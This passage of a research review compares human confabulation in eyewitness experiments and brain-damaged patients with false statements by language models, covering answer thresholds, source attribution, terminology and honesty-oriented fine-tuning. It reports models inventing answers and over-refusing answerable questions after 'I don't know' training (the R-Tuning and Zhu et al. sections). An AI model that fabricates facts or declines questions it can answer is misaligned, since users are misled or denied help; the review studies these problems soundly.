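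The results behind that average vary widely. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.84 to 2.05. Even a well-run replication could therefore find a very large effect, no effect or the reverse. The result depends a lot on what a study compares forced answers with.

| Results included | Number of results | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
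|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| Comparisons within the same people | 7 | 1.12 | 0.55 to 1.70 |
| Comparisons between groups of people | 18 | 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.70 |
| Forced answers against controls | 16 | 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.20 |
| Forced answers against voluntary ones | 9 | −0.36 | −0.60 to −0.12 |

The within-person studies compare details that a person had to invent with false details that never came up in that person's interview. But hearing a question can by itself give someone a false idea. "What logo was on the suspect's shirt?" implies that there was a logo. In two studies that Riesthuis and colleagues examined more closely, control participants who never had to invent anything were more likely to give an answer about a false detail at the final test if the interviewer had asked about it before. Some of the 1.12 is therefore an effect of leading questions.

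The same goes for the comparison between invented details and new ones in Zaragoza and colleagues' work. Their comparison between confirmation and a neutral "O.K." doesn't have this problem, because participants in both cases had heard a leading question and invented an answer, and only the interviewer's response differed. The effect of confirmatory feedback is probably the firmest finding in this literature, although only one of the relevant studies reported enough figures to be included in the meta-analysis.

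Riesthuis and colleagues conclude from the between-group result, 0.32, that there was no sign of the effect. This seems too pessimistic. Nine of those 18 results compare forced with voluntary answers, a comparison they themselves call unfair, and these point the other way. The other nine compare people who had to answer with ordinary controls, and must average well above 0.32. Where both groups heard the same leading questions, as they did in the original procedure, these are the most informative comparisons of all. Unfortunately, the analysis doesn't report them separately.

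Pezdek and colleagues compared voluntary answers with forced ones in experiments. Participants watched a video of a carjacking and answered questions about it, some of them unanswerable, like the one about the logo. One group had to answer every question, while the other could say "I don't know". When they were asked the same questions again later, everyone could say "I don't know". People who had chosen to answer the first time repeated their answers more often than people who had been forced to.

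The comparison does not show that freedom to abstain makes false memories worse, because the researchers left out the many people in the free group who said "I don't know" to the unanswerable questions. Those who remained had chosen to answer, and many of them probably believed what they said. The forced group included everyone, both people who believed their answers and people who guessed reluctantly. The comparison does suggest that an answer somebody half believes lasts longer than one they know to be a guess. Testing whether the option to abstain protects people would require comparing everyone in each group, including those who abstained.

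Missing data limit all of these conclusions. Riesthuis and colleagues couldn't obtain the figures from the 1998 experiment, and only three of the 12 studies tested children. The average effect was 0.76 in children and 0.53 in adults, a gap that could easily be due to chance, so the age difference that Ackil and Zaragoza saw remains unconfirmed. Checks for publication bias found no sign that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished.

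### Confabulation after brain damage

Witnesses in these experiments invent things because somebody insists, but some patients do so without such pressure. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition. When her doctor asked how her illness had begun, she said that she'd had a sore throat and couldn't swallow, so she couldn't go to school, and her mother had called the doctor. Her answer would be believable to someone who didn't know her age.

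Another patient, MG, told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital that day to accompany a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist did not suspect the story was false.

Some patients act on their confabulations. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an aneurysm burst near her frontal lobes. She was convinced she worked there and repeatedly walked out of her therapy sessions to see patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court.

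Clinicians usually divide such cases into provoked confabulation, in which the patient gives a false answer to a question or memory test, and spontaneous confabulation, in which the patient makes false statements without prompting. Michael Kopelman proposed this division, which has been influential because the two kinds may have different causes. Healthy people sometimes show provoked confabulation in experiments, but the psychiatrist's behaviour is very different from theirs.

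Dalla Barba and La Corte object that many cases don't fit either category. They prefer to sort confabulations by content, and report that most are habits and repeated events that the patient mistakes for one particular occasion. In the studies they cite, bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5% of the total, whether or not a question had prompted them. Schnider's category of "behaviorally spontaneous confabulation" is narrower than Kopelman's. It covers patients who act on their false ideas, have amnesia, and are confused about the date, where they are and why they are there.

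These definitions matter for judging the theories, because a researcher who counts every false answer from a patient with Alzheimer's disease as confabulation is trying to explain something different from one who counts only false answers from patients like the psychiatrist.

### Filling the gaps

The oldest and most intuitive explanation is that a patient who can't remember makes something up to fill the gap, out of embarrassment or just a wish to give an answer. This fits many provoked confabulations quite well. CA had a question to answer and presumably no memory of how her illness began. Bortolotti describes a man with frontal damage who explained his four children by saying they were adopted, which sounds like an attempt to keep his story consistent.

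When researchers ask confabulating patients questions that healthy people can't answer either, such as what they did on a certain date many years ago, the patients often just say "I don't know". So they can recognise and admit ignorance at least some of the time. If they confabulated to fill gaps in memory, we would expect them to do it most on these questions, where the gaps are largest.

This suggests that patients give false answers when something comes to mind, such as a routine from their working life, and they accept it as the answer. A question about an arbitrary date decades ago brings nothing to mind that they could mistake for the answer.

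The finding is stronger evidence against a general compulsion to answer than against a wish to save face. Nobody is ashamed of not knowing what they did on a random Wednesday, so a patient anxious to hide a failing memory has no reason to make up an answer. There are also exceptions, such as a patient described by Dalla Barba and Decaix who gave detailed answers to questions of this sort about his own past. They called the condition confabulatory hypermnesia.

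Other evidence against gap-filling doesn't depend on those questions. Nobody had asked the psychiatrist anything when she left to see her patients. Many people with severe amnesia have far larger memory gaps and don't confabulate, so the size of the gap can't explain why some people do.

### Failed search and failed checking

A second theory, which the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch did much to develop, attributes confabulation to faulty retrieval. To remember an episode from their life, a person usually has to think of where to look, put the fragments in order and check whether the result makes sense. If damage to the frontal lobes disrupts this strategic retrieval, the patient may recall a real memory from the wrong period and not notice that it can't be right. The theory is close to source monitoring, and Johnson and Mitchell also attribute confabulation to frontal damage that disrupts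 the evaluation of memories.

McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, review evidence that frontal damage impairs the search. In early studies, patients with frontal lesions recalled fewer events from their lives than healthy people did. Their recall correlated more strongly with their scores on planning tests than with their scores on ordinary memory tests. They also made larger errors when placing events on a timeline than patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus.

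One study followed patients through sixteen events and tested them afterwards. Those with frontal damage recalled slightly fewer events than healthy people and made no spontaneous effort to put them in order, but they described the events they recalled in as much detail as healthy people did. Patients with medial temporal damage recalled fewer events and described them poorly. So memories may survive frontal damage even when the ability to organise them does not, and a person in that state could well mistake a scene from her old job for something happening this week.

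Poor searching should mostly make people remember less, though, and in these studies it did. For the theory to explain false memories, checking must fail too. Schnider has evidence against this second step, at least for his group of patients. In the standard laboratory tests of this kind of checking, people must deliberately work out where they met an item before. Performance on these tests doesn't predict who will confabulate and act on it. If he is right, the process that leads healthy witnesses to believe their inventions doesn't explain the psychiatrist's case.

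Dalla Barba and La Corte report that confabulators usually keep most of their general knowledge. This is also a difficulty for the view that confabulation comes from a faulty memory search, which should affect facts as well as personal episodes. A defender of that view can reasonably answer that naming the president takes hardly any searching. A fair test would therefore ask for facts that are as hard to retrieve as the events of a day in the patient's own life.

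### A filter for the present

Schnider's own theory is that as thoughts about the past and future come to mind, the brain quickly marks those that have nothing to do with the present situation, before any deliberate check. He calls this reality filtering. The psychiatrist really had treated patients, but in his account the thought of them returned without the mark, so she got up to see them.

He tests the filter with a simple task. People look at a long series of pictures and say "yes" whenever one has already appeared in that series. The first run is easy because any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. The second run uses the same pictures and instructions. Now every picture looks familiar, so when a bicycle, for example, first appears in this run, people have to sense that the familiarity comes from the earlier run and say "no".

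Healthy people can tell without effort whether a picture has already appeared in the current run, and patients who have amnesia but don't confabulate perform about as well in later runs as in earlier ones. But patients who confuse reality increasingly say "yes" to pictures that have not yet appeared in the current run, even when the runs are half an hour to an hour apart. The more of these errors patients made, the more confused they were about the date and their surroundings. As individual patients recovered on the task, they also stopped confabulating. The task doesn't require patients to fill a gap, since they can say "no" as easily as "yes".

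Schnider traces the filter to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eye sockets. The lesions of 14 such patients overlapped most there, and the area became active in healthy people during the later runs. Recordings of electrical activity suggest that the filter works 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, while recognition comes at 400 to 600. If so, a thought has already passed as real by the time the patients are aware of it, which would explain why arguing with them does so little good.

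Schnider suggests that the filter uses extinction, a much older ability that lets an animal stop responding to a signal that no longer leads to a reward. Monkeys with damage to the corresponding area have particular trouble with extinction, and the area has many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. His group had patients with amnesia predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others but were slower to drop it when it stopped working. Similarly, the psychiatrist never found the patients she expected but didn't conclude that she was wrong to expect them. Healthy volunteers also made more false "yes" responses in a hard version of the picture task after taking L-dopa, which raises dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks it.

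This evidence is more direct than the evidence for the other theories, but most of it comes from one research group studying one syndrome. The link with extinction is the least certain part, because if one area of the brain supports both abilities, damage to it would impair both even if neither depended on the other.

The theory was built to explain confusion about the present, but patients also make false statements about their past. Schnider argues that people store their thoughts along with their experiences, so an unfiltered thought goes into memory as if it had happened. Patients sometimes recall events that they had only talked about. This could explain MG's friend, but it seems a less natural explanation for CA's sore throat, which could simply be a real childhood memory given in answer to the wrong question.

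### A disturbed sense of personal time

Patients confabulate about the present and the future as well as the past. One patient said he was looking forward to the end of a test session because he had to go and buy clothes, then tried to leave the hospital, saying that a taxi was waiting downstairs. In 20 patients with various kinds of brain damage, researchers found confabulation about all three periods, while knowledge of public events was relatively intact. Dalla Barba and La Corte therefore argue that the problem extends beyond memory to what they call temporal consciousness, the ability to experience oneself as having a past, a present and a future.

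They distinguish temporal consciousness from knowing consciousness, which deals with impersonal facts. In temporal consciousness, someone normally thinks of a pen as a unique thing, the one she bought last week and will use this afternoon, whereas in knowing consciousness she thinks of it as just a pen. In confabulation, patients treat something general as if it were unique. CA must have had sore throats and missed school as a child, and she turned this general knowledge into an account of the day her illness began.

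This explains well why most confabulations are ordinary and why patients also confabulate about the future, which is harder to explain as faulty retrieval. But Schnider also traces his patients' false ideas mostly to old habits, so we can't use the content of confabulations to choose between the two theories. "Temporal consciousness" also may not explain much, because saying that patients who are confused about past, present and future have a disordered sense of them nearly restates the symptoms.

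Dalla Barba and La Corte make the theory testable by assigning temporal consciousness to the hippocampus. They argue that patients who completely lose the hippocampus on both sides lose their personal sense of time and have amnesia without confabulation. Patients who confabulate, in their view, have enough of the hippocampus left to keep a sense of time, but it works badly. As evidence, they cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none with hippocampal damage, and another 28 patients whose hippocampi were also normal.

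Schnider denies this. He reports that hippocampal damage in his patients is often absent but can be maximal, and that it doesn't protect anyone from confabulating. He states that every patient on record with a well-defined lesion and this kind of confusion had damage to the orbitofrontal area or to regions directly connected with it. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that spontaneous confabulation also occurs without damage there, and that lesions in more than 20 parts of the brain can lead to some kind of confabulation. The two sides are partly describing different patients, since Schnider excludes dementia and acute confusion. That can't explain their disagreement over the hippocampus, because a single well-documented patient who confabulates without a hippocampus would refute the stronger claim.

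A review by McCormick and colleagues gives a separate reason to doubt that the hippocampus deals with time at all. Some patients with hippocampal damage can't picture an invented scene even when the task has nothing to do with their own past or future, though not every study has found this. They may have lost the ability to construct a scene in the mind, which people need to remember last summer, plan the next one, or imagine a beach they have never visited.

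## Which human mechanisms carry over to language models

Witnesses and patients give false answers for several reasons, and some of these could apply to a language model even if others don't. The closest match between people and models is in the decision whether to answer.

### The threshold for answering

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, split a memory report into three steps. A person retrieves a best candidate answer, estimates the probability $P_a$ that it is right, and gives it only if

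$$P_a \ge P_{rc}.$$

The threshold $P_{rc}$ depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. It falls to zero when an examiner demands an answer to every question.

To test this, they gave 71 students the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question and rate their confidence. The second time, they could skip questions. Everyone won one shekel for a right answer, but a wrong answer cost one group one shekel and the other group ten. The table covers the students who had to produce their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

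| Condition | Answers given that were right | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Must answer everything | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| May skip, wrong answer costs 1 | 76.4% | 38.0% |
| May skip, wrong answer costs 10 | 88.1% | 38.5% |

The last row understates how many right answers were lost under the harsher penalty, because the students who faced it had done better on the first test. When Koriat and Goldsmith corrected for this, they found that the harsher penalty did reduce the number of right answers.

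The formula that Kalai and colleagues use for models sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is one, and at 91% when it is ten. The students' estimated thresholds averaged 61% and 84%, so they raised their thresholds for the larger penalty, but by less than the formula prescribes.

This mechanism carries over well. Kang and colleagues' models abstained or guessed depending on the reward for abstaining. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) add that people can also give a vaguer answer instead of withholding one. A model can learn this too, as Kang and colleagues' model did when it stopped inventing a plot for *Sam and Friends*.

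But people and models set the threshold differently. The students had just had to answer 60 questions, often by guessing, yet they skipped about half of them as soon as the rules allowed it. When Koriat and Goldsmith varied the order of the two tests in a second experiment, students who had to guess first were, if anything, more cautious afterwards. So a round of forced guessing doesn't seem to give people a habit of guessing, whereas ten training examples were enough to stop Llama-3.1 from refusing. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effect remains when the rules change. Instructions can still move the threshold somewhat, since leading models abstained more when Kalai and colleagues stated a penalty in the question.

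### True answers and approved guesses

Fine-tuning on unknown facts differs from forced confabulation, its seemingly obvious human parallel, because a witness under pressure makes up a false answer, while the volunteer who answered "Dear Prudence" supplied a true one. If Qwen memorises that answer, it has learned a fact. Any harm will appear in its answers to other questions, whereas witness researchers look for harm in the details that the witness invented.

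Fine-tuning may therefore teach a model a rule for when to answer without planting a false memory. This happened in Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment, where every training answer was correct but the model still invented answers to new questions. The witness experiments don't show anything similar, and the students quickly went back to skipping questions, which suggests that people don't generalise from forced answers in this way.

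Some training answers are false, as were some of the reasoning steps from Jiang and colleagues' teacher model. Training on such answers could teach a model false facts. The human parallel would be reading a misleading report that a burglar stole jewellery, because in both cases the learner is given the false information and doesn't invent it.

Rewarding a model's own guesses is closer to the interviewer's "That's right". The model produces an answer, and training makes that answer more likely. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an answer $a$ to question $q$ that earns a reward $r$ moves the weights in the direction

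$$r\,\nabla \log p(a \mid q).$$

If a false answer receives a high score, the language model becomes more likely to repeat it. Kang and colleagues' first reward model would have given high scores to many fabricated claims, because it overrated texts on unfamiliar subjects.

With a reward of 1, the formula gives the same update as supervised fine-tuning on the same answer, so the update doesn't depend on whether the model or someone else wrote the answer. The source matters only because a model samples answers it is already fairly likely to give, while a volunteer may write one it would almost never give. Witnesses, by contrast, accepted their own inventions more readily than false details that were new to them. A witness can also reasonably treat approval as evidence, since the interviewer might know what happened. The effect of approval therefore carries over only in part, and more to reinforcement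 learning than to supervised fine-tuning.

### Interference between similar memories

Interference also carries over in part. Someone who hears a list containing "thread" and "haystack" may remember hearing "needle", and a model that learns about Bergadena may start to get Milan wrong. Similarity causes both errors, but the person adds a word that wasn't on the list, while the model stops giving a right answer. The Volvo bus question is closer to the "needle" error, because the model gave a related answer, BMW, without any new training.

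Neither the witness experiments nor the clinical cases offer a parallel for a model that starts to fail on facts it knew well. The witness experiments measure false additions to memory, and confabulating patients usually keep most of their general knowledge.

### Facts without their sources

A human memory contains clues to its origin but no explicit record of it. A language model has even less information about where its knowledge came from, because pretraining rewards it for predicting text but not for recording which document the text came from.

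Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to supply the missing source label. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 short documents about invented people, and gave each document its own identifier. They used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and name the document that supported each answer, and tested it on the other half.

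When a document's identifier appeared only once, at the end, the model learned the facts but cited their sources poorly. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly but named the right document for only 47.3% of those correct answers, even though it had been trained to remember its sources.

With real documents, the gap is much larger. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 7B on encyclopedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written documents. One version appended the title to each passage. Another, called active indexing, added generated exercises in recalling facts from a named document or identifying the source documents for a fact.

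| Model | Answer accuracy, scientific papers | Correct citations, scientific papers | Correct citations, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further pretraining | 65.9% | 0.6% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, titles appended | 65.7% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen, active indexing | 66.6% | 32.6% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1, not trained for this | 93.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

GPT-4.1 had a harder task than the Qwen models because it could write any title, while they could choose only from real ones. Still, it had far more knowledge than the Qwen models but could not correctly cite any of it outside Wikipedia.

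The Wikipedia scores are higher partly because an article's title usually names its subject, so a model can guess the title from the answer. People guess in a similar way when they credit a left-wing statement to a left-wing newspaper. But guessing doesn't explain all of the improvement. In a separate test on the newly written documents, a model with active indexing got 56% of its citations right when the title was easy to guess and 40% right when it was hardest to guess.

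Models keep some trace of when they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in turn, replacing the names of famous people with random strings. A simple classifier reading the model's internal states could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last more than 90% of the time. After extra training, the model itself could report which set a name came from with about 80% accuracy, including for names not used in that training.

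This may partly reflect familiarity, since the direction that separated names the model had seen from names it hadn't also ordered the six sets. But source loss clearly carries over. It is the normal result of training a model, because training mostly doesn't reward storing where information came from, whereas people lose source information they could have kept.

### Telling where an answer came from

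A better test of source monitoring is whether a model can judge where an answer it has just given came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) showed four models a one-sentence document, asked a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge.

A model could work this out by rereading the document. To test that, the team waited until the model had answered, then edited its key-value cache, the internal record of earlier tokens that later tokens draw on. Removing or replacing the document's part of the record never changed the reply. The team then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the record of the question and answer from one run into the other. The reply then always matched the run the record came from, even though the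 visible text had not changed.

So these models attribute an answer to a source based on a trace left while answering, which resembles how people judge a memory by its qualities. The result covers only runs in which the model first gave the expected answer and source. The trace might also show only that a document supported the answer, not that the model used the document.

More importantly for confabulation, the test offered only two labels, "context" and "knowledge", and most of its questions were easy. Neither label fits a model that invents the location of a village, because it has used neither a document nor a stored fact. A test that asked about unfamiliar places, supplied an irrelevant document, and added "guess" as a third label would show whether the trace separates recall from invention.

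The signal also needn't appear in what a model writes. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared models' internal states with and without a passage in the prompt. A classifier could use the difference to tell passages old enough to be in the pretraining data from newer ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached at most 0.60. But the signal collapsed on another benchmark, and it indicates only that a model may have seen a passage before, not where a particular answer came from.

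### Delay

After one week, Chrobak and Zaragoza's witnesses resisted the prank they had invented, but after eight weeks they often reported it as real. Time alone does not change a language model this way, because its weights stay fixed once training ends. Only more training or more text in the conversation can change its answers.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) used a task from human memory research to test the effect of more text. Six open models either received a pair of words or received one word and supplied the second. When asked straight away who had supplied the second word, they always recognised their own. In another experiment, the question came only after a block of ten or twenty pairs. Without feedback, the models recognised 38% of their own words and 76% of the ones they had received, an average of 57%, when guessing would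 give 50%.

The models mostly attributed their own words to the user. People make the same kind of mistake with word pairs, often mistaking a word they imagined for one they saw. But the models' errors came from having more material to sort through and didn't require a delay.

Further training gives a slightly closer match. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model for another 30 epochs on all six sets mixed together, and the classifier's accuracy at telling the first set from the last fell from over 90% to about 63%. Information about the facts' origin faded while their content stayed, as in the witnesses. But rehearsal of the facts caused the fading, and the experiment didn't test whether the model became more likely to state falsehoods. Delay doesn't carry over as an explanation for errors after fine-tuning. PaLM 2-S got worse with more epochs because it was memorising more new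 facts.

### When the check itself fails

A sensible confidence threshold for answering doesn't help if the confidence estimates are wrong. In their second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. Students' average confidence was about the same on both kinds, 31% and 32%, but they got 28% of the ordinary questions right and only 12% of the deceptive ones. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary questions and 0.26 for deceptive ones.

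The students' control still worked even though their monitoring had failed, since they answered when they felt confident and skipped when they didn't, with much the same threshold for both kinds of question. Koriat and Goldsmith's simulations show that in the extreme case, where confidence carries no information, skipping questions throws away right answers without making the remaining answers more reliable.

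Models can fail in the same way. Fu and colleagues' model was most confident in a wrong answer when it gave that answer nearly every time, and a familiar name can switch off a model's default refusal. Raising the threshold for answering wouldn't fix either error. The models in Ranjan and colleagues' delayed test did worse than the students because, after controlling for other factors, their confidence didn't predict whether they had named the right source. Feedback after each judgement improved the models' recognition of their own words but made their confidence less informative.

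The clinical theories carry over less well. No one has identified a counterpart in models to Schnider's filter, which is supposed to mark thoughts that don't belong to the present. Patients also often say "I don't know" to questions that nobody could answer, apparently because nothing comes to mind. But a language model always has a most likely answer, since its probabilities must add up to one, so it has to learn when to make "I don't know" more likely than that answer.

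A person can also stop and check a memory against other facts. A model that answers directly has no separate step for this, but developers can add one, such as Kalai and colleagues' check on whether two answers agree.

### What to call the error

These mixed results bear on whether "confabulation" is the right word for what a model makes up. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) list several reasons in *Confabulation* to prefer it to "hallucination". It doesn't suggest that a model perceives anything, a point they take from Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023). It also implies no intent to deceive, and it describes something healthy people do.

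Smith, Greaves and Panch define confabulation as producing narrative details that, "while incorrect, are not recognized as such". This definition fits a witness who believes her own false account of a prank. It fits a language model less clearly, because the model may have an internal signal that it lacks the fact and answer anyway.

Sui and colleagues go further and define confabulation as an impulse to tell a coherent story, which they regard as potentially valuable. Their evidence is that false responses in three dialogue datasets scored higher for "narrativity", a classifier's estimate of how much a text resembles a story. But people wrote the responses in one dataset and some of those in another. The third pairs false ChatGPT responses with correct ones, and their average scores were 0.655 and 0.638 respectively, about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. This is weak support for a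 storytelling impulse in language models.

The word "confabulation" can also encourage people to attribute beliefs to a model. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) describes prompts that refer to a nonexistent section of examples. It compares the effect to provoked confabulation in patients and suggests that models "may honestly believe" the section is there. A model might instead follow the instruction without representing the section as real, and the comparison with patients isn't evidence for either explanation.

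In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks and two fellow philosophers proposed the term "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that "hallucination" and "confabulation" wrongly suggest that a system normally aims at the truth and occasionally slips. Their term has the advantage of covering lucky guesses as well as false ones.

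The term "bullshit" is too broad, though. If everything a model writes is bullshit, the word doesn't distinguish an answer the model gives correctly every time from a town it has made up. Indifference also poorly describes a model that has learned to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, whether or not a model can have concerns. "Fabrication" can suggest deliberate forgery, but it at least applies only to the invented answers.

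### When a model guesses right

A model that has never read where a village is may answer "Poland" because the name sounds Polish, and be right. This counts as confabulation only if a confabulation can be true, which several philosophers accept. Bortolotti prefers definitions based on poor grounding, because someone without the relevant evidence can still be right by accident.

Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, gives the example of a patient who has lost access to the facts of his life but happens to say his correct age. Bernecker counts this as confabulation because the answer has the wrong causal history. In his account, a real memory depends on an earlier representation of the same thing, so a different past would have led to a different report. He doesn't define confabulation by a lack of justification, because some genuine memories are unjustified and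 some confabulations are justified.

Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, rejects the causal requirement. He treats remembering as a kind of imagination that can build an accurate picture of an event without any information retained from it. In his view, a confabulation is the product of an unreliable process, whether or not it is true.

Both accounts concern people who believe they are remembering, so applying them to a model requires dropping that condition. Each account then counts as confabulation some correct answers that the other does not.

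| How the model got the right answer | Bernecker | Michaelian |
|---|---|---|
| It never read the fact, and its guesses from names are usually wrong | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| It never read the fact, but its guesses from names are usually right | Confabulation | Not confabulation |
| It read the fact, which still influences its answers, but it rarely gets such questions right | Could be memory | Confabulation |

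Scott McGrew's occupation might belong in the last row. PaLM 2-S gave the right answer, "journalist", once in 170 tries. That answer could still count as remembering on Bernecker's account if something about McGrew in the training data made it more likely. It would not count on Michaelian's account, because a process that usually gives "film director" or "actor" is too unreliable.

A problem with Michaelian's account is that whether an answer counts as confabulation depends on how broadly we describe the process that produced it. Guessing a village's country from its name may be reliable for Polish villages but unreliable for villages in general, so the same answer could be confabulation under one description and not under the other. Bernecker's account avoids this problem but makes the model's usefulness irrelevant, since a guess from a name would be confabulation even if such guesses were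 right 99% of the time.

Michaelian also distinguishes remembering from relearning, in which someone merely repeats information from an outside source, such as an old diary entry, and mistakes it for a memory. A model that copies an answer from a document in its prompt does something similar. Yu and colleagues' blind spot is the difficulty of distinguishing this copying from recall when both produce the same words.

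Michaelian's test is easier to apply because it needs only a count of right and wrong answers to similar questions. Bernecker's is harder to apply to people because nobody can rerun a person's past. With a small model, though, an experimenter can train a second copy on the same text, changed only to put the village in Peru instead of Poland. If the second copy still answers "Poland", the first was guessing.

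## Choosing training data for honesty

A developer who finds a training answer that goes beyond the base model's knowledge has five options. The three explanations of why models state falsehoods support different options, and every option has a drawback.

| Choice | Explanations that favour it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer | Pretraining, which treats fine-tuning data as a minor cause | Practice at answering without knowledge, and possible damage to old facts |
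| Delete the whole example | Habit and damage | Loss of everything else the answer teaches |
| Cut only the unknown claims | Habit and damage | Less informative answers, and errors in deciding what to cut |
| Replace it with the model's own answer | Damage, and habit if the model's answer is true | Training on the model's own mistakes |
| Relabel it "I don't know" | All three | Refusals of questions the model could answer |

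Deleting every answer that contains an unknown claim wastes data when answers are long, even though it seems the safest choice. Becker and colleagues classed about 13% of the claims in their OpenAssistant data as unknown to Qwen3-4B. Only 1,134 of the 3,467 answers contained no such claim, so deleting the rest would discard two-thirds of the answers to remove 13% of the claims. Deletion could also make any unknown facts that remain more harmful, because it removes many known facts too. Dang and colleagues found that a few unknown facts did severe harm when the training set had no known facts of the same type.

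### Marking answers as unsure

Early methods worked on short questions and answers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had a model answer each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the recorded answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The main version of R-Tuning therefore still trains the model on every unknown fact. If the damage account is right, this should cause about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning, though it gives the model a way to mark its guesses as unsure.

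R-Tuning had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues used a score that is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On subjects left out of training, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, but LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

They also tried a version that doesn't use the recorded answers to judge what the model knows. It draws ten answers to each question and calculates their entropy,

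$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the ten that give answer $j$. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". This measures consistency, which can be misleading. Qwen named "Beautiful Day" all ten times when asked about the verse from "Dear Prudence". Its entropy would be zero, so this method would train it to say "Dear Prudence" and add "I am sure".

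*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) proposed separate scores for the two ways a model can misjudge when to decline. Prudence, $P$, measures how far it declines questions it can't answer correctly. Over-conservativeness, $C$, measures how far it declines questions it could have answered before training. The overall score is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P + (1 - C)\big).$$

A model that always declines and a model that never does both score 0.5, so neither extreme looks good.

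Over-refusal was a serious problem. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" cut a model's accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions.

One reason they give is that similar questions can get opposite labels. A model may know which city O'Hare airport is in but not which city Chicago Rockford airport is in, and learning to decline the second question can make it decline the first too. This looks like the interference that Kaplan and colleagues described. In their formula, raising the score of "I don't know" for one airport also raises it for any airport with an overlapping key.

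The other reason is that the labels go out of date. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on multiple-choice questions it already answered well. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 50%. Labels based on the original model would have taught it to decline some questions it was becoming able to answer.

They propose doing a trial run first and relabeling only the questions on which the model doesn't improve, starting with those where its answers vary most. A question that always gets the same wrong answer, like the one about the song, would probably drop out of the training set.

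Labeling a question as known or unknown from a single answer, as R-Tuning does, adds errors. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the question's label depends on chance.

### Training on the model's own answers

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, replace human answers to factual questions with the base model's own. They assume that a model mostly knows what it writes, so they don't label individual facts. They ask a fine-tuned model whether each prompt needs a factual answer. For those that do, they show the base model five similar prompts with human answers and sample ten answers from it. They keep the human answers to other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

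The idea came from a small experiment in which Llama 2 7B was trained on biographies it had written with the help of a search system. About 55% of the facts in those biographies were correct, compared with 39% when the model wrote without help. Yet training on the more accurate biographies produced a slightly less accurate model, with 35.7% of its facts correct, compared with 37.9% after training on those it wrote without help.

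They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 OpenAssistant prompts. The table gives average results for 183 biographies.

| Training answers | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model with five examples in the prompt) | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Human | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Model's own | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.5% |
| Model's own for factual prompts, human for the rest | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |

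Mixing the two sources removed about a quarter of the wrong facts and hardly any correct ones. It also gave better general answers than using only the model's own answers, which supports separating factual prompts from the rest. But on another set of 141 factual prompts, the share of correct facts didn't improve.

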